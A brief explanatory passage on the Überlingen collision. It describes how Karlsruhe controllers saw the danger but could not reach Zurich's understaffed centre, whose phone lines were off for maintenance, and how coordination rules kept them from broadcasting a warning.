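An alarm alerted controllers in Karlsruhe to the danger more than two minutes before the Überlingen collision, and they tried eleven times to telephone Zurich. Technicians there had switched off the direct lines for maintenance, and the only controller on duty was handling two workstations while his colleague rested. The Karlsruhe controllers could have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but the rules required them to coordinate first with the controller they couldn't reach.
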